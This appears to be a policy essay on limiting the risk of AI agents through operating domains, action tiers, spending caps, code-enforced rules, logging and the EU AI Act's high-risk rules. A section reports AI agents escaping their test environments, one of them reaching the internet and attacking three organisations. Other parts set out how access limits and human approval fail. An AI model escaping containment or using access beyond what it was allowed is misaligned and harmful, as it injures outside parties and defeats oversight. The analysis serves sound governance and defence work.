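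Spending caps work well only if they cover the right total. A cap on single payments, like a crash rate per mile, doesn't account for how much the system does. Suppose an agent may pay up to $200 at a time, a fault makes it send 60 wrong payments an hour, and someone notices after two hours. The loss could reach $24,000, or $1.2 million if 50 copies of the agent have the same fault. A daily cap of $1,000 per agent would limit the loss from all 50 to $50,000, and a shared cap on the account could limit it further.

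### An operating domain for AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. She argued that general-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to assess their overall risk. Developers would instead carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying aircraft in general. Her version of the ODD describes the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, the protected groups it could affect, and assets such as data and computing power.

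In Khlaaf's view, defining the domain makes an assessment possible, but the assessment is still necessary. A company that named ten uses for its model would have to do ten assessments. She also did not settle how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Later proposals pay more attention to what an agent may do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules that must always hold, applicable regulations, and a level of autonomy. Its example is an agent that looks for money laundering. The agent may flag suspicious activity and file reports with the authorities, but may not approve loans or make trades, and must never tell customers that it has reported them. An agent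 with more autonomy must pass more tests, with a higher pass mark.

Their trial at a Vietnamese bank shows that an agent can make errors inside its envelope. The agent screened new customers against sanctions lists while staff kept it from affecting real decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list, because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Both errors occurred in its approved task of checking names. The Eiheiji cart was similarly inside its envelope when it hit a bicycle on a cycle path. Tests found the bank agent's fault, but tests can miss requirements. In a wider experiment, the scenarios that Tuan and Sanyal generated covered only 48% of the regulatory requirements, though this was more than the 33% covered by a common alternative method.

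*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed scheme. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Each profile is a testable claim that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated ODD, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The scheme sorts actions into twelve classes, mostly by how easy they are to reverse. The classes range from reading records, through contacting customers and moving money, to changing permissions and creating further agents.

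On this scale, a read-only agent that works entirely alone is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. But the scale leaves out data leaks and theft, so a separate rating of data sensitivity has to cover part of that risk.

The profile also bases its autonomy ratings on evidence. In its middle tier, a person approves every important action, and an agent qualifies only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time, edit some proposals and reject others. If they approve everything by reflex, the agent moves up a tier, whatever its settings are. Employers can check by occasionally inserting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. California's DMV had no comparable test when it accepted that a supervising driver kept Tesla's software at Level 2.

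A profile would normally lapse if the deployment gains a new use or a more consequential type of action, loses an important control, or switches to a new model that could behave differently. Agents that work together need a joint profile, because one could retrieve data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, even though no single agent has permission to do all three.

Permissions set in advance can also become wrong during a task. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue for checks at three stages. The first compares the plan with the user's instructions and the rules, the second compares the current situation with the ODD, and the third monitors the action as it happens. In their example, a care robot plans to visit three rooms, but a clinical procedure then puts one off limits, so the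 second check blocks that visit.

If each of the three checks works 99% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all three work about 97% of the time. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance that every check works on every task is only about 5%. Not every failed check leads to harm, but an agent that does hundreds of tasks a day needs much more reliable checks.

### Sorting agents into tiers

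In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose dividing robots and AI agents into three tiers. The lowest, "Confined Actors", includes factory robot arms, recommendation algorithms and diagnostic AI. The main test for this tier is whether a system plays little part in people's social lives, although the name suggests tight technical limits. They place companion robots in the middle tier because people become attached to them.

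Confined Actors would still need strict safety certification, and their makers would face enhanced product liability. These requirements are light only compared with those for the higher tiers, which add duties of care or a limited form of legal personhood.

This test is a poor guide to the harm an agent can do through its access. Ning and Ding write that a system with no body and no social role can score highly on computation and reasoning and still be a Confined Actor. An agent that administers a company's servers could fit that description and cause far more damage than a companion robot could.

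Their call for repeated assessment is more useful. They would reclassify a system after a major software update, after an initial period of perhaps 12 months, or when people report that its relationships with users have changed. They also warn that a manufacturer may understate its product's social role to stay in a lower tier ("tier gaming"), and they want independent auditors to check. None of their triggers clearly covers an agent that receives a new password or tool while its software stays the same, though Hsu and colleagues' list does cover a more powerful tool.

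Singapore launched its framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The framework advises companies on how to deploy agents responsibly and does not create a class of agents with lighter legal requirements. It recommends judging risk by several factors together, including the sensitivity of the data, the reversibility of actions, the complexity of the task and the agent's autonomy.

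One of its case studies shows how a company can set different levels of oversight for different tasks. Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
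| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Software releases, permission changes | Nothing |

Scoring tasks separately is better than giving the whole agent one rating. But Dayos treats every action in tier 1 as reversible, which seems too generous. An administrator can cancel a password reset granted to an impostor but can't recover what the impostor copied in the meantime. The tiers can also overlap, since granting an access request often means changing a permission. The agent itself decides whether to resolve each request or pass it on, so it could mistakenly treat a tier 3 change as tier 1. Dayos plans to reconsider whether the agent could handle some tier 3 work as safeguards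 improve, so these limits may loosen over time too.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk through two routes, neither based on an agent's permissions. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The second covers listed uses in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Both depend heavily on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

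Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people can't qualify. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and has to document its reasons. As with the disputed Level 2 label, this leaves the first judgment to the company that benefits.

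Suppose one agent sorts job applications by vacancy and another ranks the applicants. The first agent's work could qualify as a narrow procedural task, but the second's almost certainly could not. However, both might read the same applications and write to the same folder, so an inspector who looked only at their permissions couldn't tell them apart. An office assistant that can delete all of a company's files may not be high-risk under the Act, because the Act lists high-risk systems by use rather than access.

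Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines require human oversight for high-risk systems, and that adding it doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. A company therefore couldn't argue, as Uber did in California, that the rules didn't apply because an employee was watching the system.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify because a provider can advertise them for almost anything and then forbid high-risk uses in the terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if the provider's materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system is high-risk. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing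 promote the same uses.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers mention recruitment or legal research in their advertising. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The public consultation ran until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

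The draft makes it harder to sell a product for a use that its manual disclaims. But a provider could still satisfy the draft by excluding recruitment in every document and advertisement, even if its system ranks CVs whenever someone asks. That exclusion would be a stated limit, like Tesla's list of suitable roads. A customer who then adapts the system for recruitment can take on the provider's legal duties, which gives customers a reason to be careful but doesn't stop the system from ranking CVs.

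The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Commission's draft says the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market by a cut-off date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An agent can become much more dangerous when its owner gives it a new password, and it isn't obvious that this counts as a design change.

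### Agents that left their test environments

In summer 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises both disclosures.

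A test environment is about the strictest domain an agent can have, since nothing the agent does there should affect anything outside. The companies that built these agents also ran the tests, so they had more knowledge and control than most customers will. The incidents show that a test environment can fail badly enough to harm organisations that had no part in the test, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tests the companies ran. Ning and Ding's scheme might well have put these agents in its lowest tier, because they had no bodies and little social role.

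The European Commission's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

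On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute its scope. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

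The research exemption allows lighter oversight in exchange for a limit on deployment. This makes sense while a system stays in the laboratory, where it can hurt few people. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody planned for these agents to reach real systems, and it is unclear whether an accident counts as such testing. European drone rules deal with a similar problem in advance by requiring stronger containment when more people are nearby. A comparable rule for AI tests would base containment requirements on how capable the model is and what it could reach if it got out.

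### Why an access limit is weaker than a speed cap

An access limit is software that someone has to configure correctly. It gives no physical guarantee like that of a vehicle moving at 25 mph, which has a fixed amount of kinetic energy however badly its software behaves. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential allows it to write. An inspector who checked only the policy would put the agent in the wrong class.

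Access to one system can also give an agent access to many others. Suppose an agent can reach three systems, each of those holds passwords for four others, and each of those holds passwords for four more. The agent could then reach 63 systems, although its permissions list only three. Access to an email account has a similar effect, since many services send password resets by email.

Distance offers no protection either. European drone rules need to cover only the area a drone could reach in three minutes, but an agent that gets onto the internet can reach systems anywhere. So *k*, the relative risk of operating outside the domain, could be enormous. If an ordinary task causes $1 of harm on average and a task that leaves the domain causes $10,000, one exit in 10,000 tasks doubles the total harm. A large company's agents might do that many tasks in a day.

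An agent can also be capable of far more than its job requires. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, such as an airline assistant with only booking tools, from general-purpose agents that can edit files, run commands and use the internet. But a company can build the airline assistant on the same language model as a general-purpose agent. In this respect, the assistant is more like an e-bike whose speed limit is only a software setting than like a golf car.

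Upgrades make this worse because an agent with a better model may find ways to use its existing permissions that the old one could not, and a customer might see no change in the list of tools. A speed cap, by contrast, still sets the same limit after a software update.

Human approval is a weak substitute for a firm limit. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for people to catch every unauthorised action in time, and that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and misplaced trust. A clerk who reviews 400 actions in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk will see a bad one about every two and a half days, which is too rarely to stay alert. Drivers who supervised Autopilot had a similar problem staying alert.

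### Testing, logging and revoking access

Digital limits also have advantages over limits on vehicles. The best evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who studied rules that ordinary code enforces before an agent acts. In one benchmark, an airline agent could wrongly cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the rule against this was only in its written instructions. A simple check of the flight's status would block the cancellation whatever the model decided.

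One study found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks, nearly all of them with simple checks. When the requirements appeared only in the agents' instructions, agents violated the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Fixed rules eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because a blocked action prompted them to try a permitted one.

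Better models also follow instructions more reliably. In one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%, and current models are much more capable than either. But better training only makes violations rarer, while a correctly written rule can make some of them impossible.

This reply works best for narrow agents. Code can enforce a rule such as "refunds above $50 require approval", but it can't enforce an instruction to avoid anything unsafe until someone defines "unsafe". Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. The rest were all for domain-specific agents. Even there, fixed rules could not enforce about a quarter of the requirements in the three benchmarks the team studied closely.

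Software agents can be tested much faster than vehicles on the road. At one attempt per second, the roughly 3,000 error-free trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 take about 50 minutes. However, the result applies only to the kinds of attempt tested, and a capable agent or an attacker may try something the testers didn't think of.

Logs can reveal problems that cause no visible harm, such as an agent's blocked or improper requests. A rule could require companies to record every tool call and report attempts to cross a limit, which would warn regulators well before any damage. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and someone outside the team that runs the agent has to read the log.

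Many companies now build agents on a shared platform, which makes central control possible. Hsu and colleagues propose a ceiling on what agents on each platform can do, enforced by making forbidden actions unavailable in the software rather than only prohibiting them by policy. If one agent exceeded the ceiling, it would disprove the claim that the platform enforces its ceiling and void the profile of every agent that relied on that claim. The drawback of a shared platform is that one badly written permission can appear in thousands of agents at once.

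A company can cancel the credentials of its whole fleet of software agents within seconds, while a vehicle has to stop somewhere safe. But someone has to notice the problem first. If noticing it and cancelling access takes three minutes, an agent that takes five actions a second will have taken 900. Staff can restore an altered record from a backup, but a completed payment or a leaked file may be impossible to undo. A built-in delay before a payment or message goes out would give someone time to stop it.
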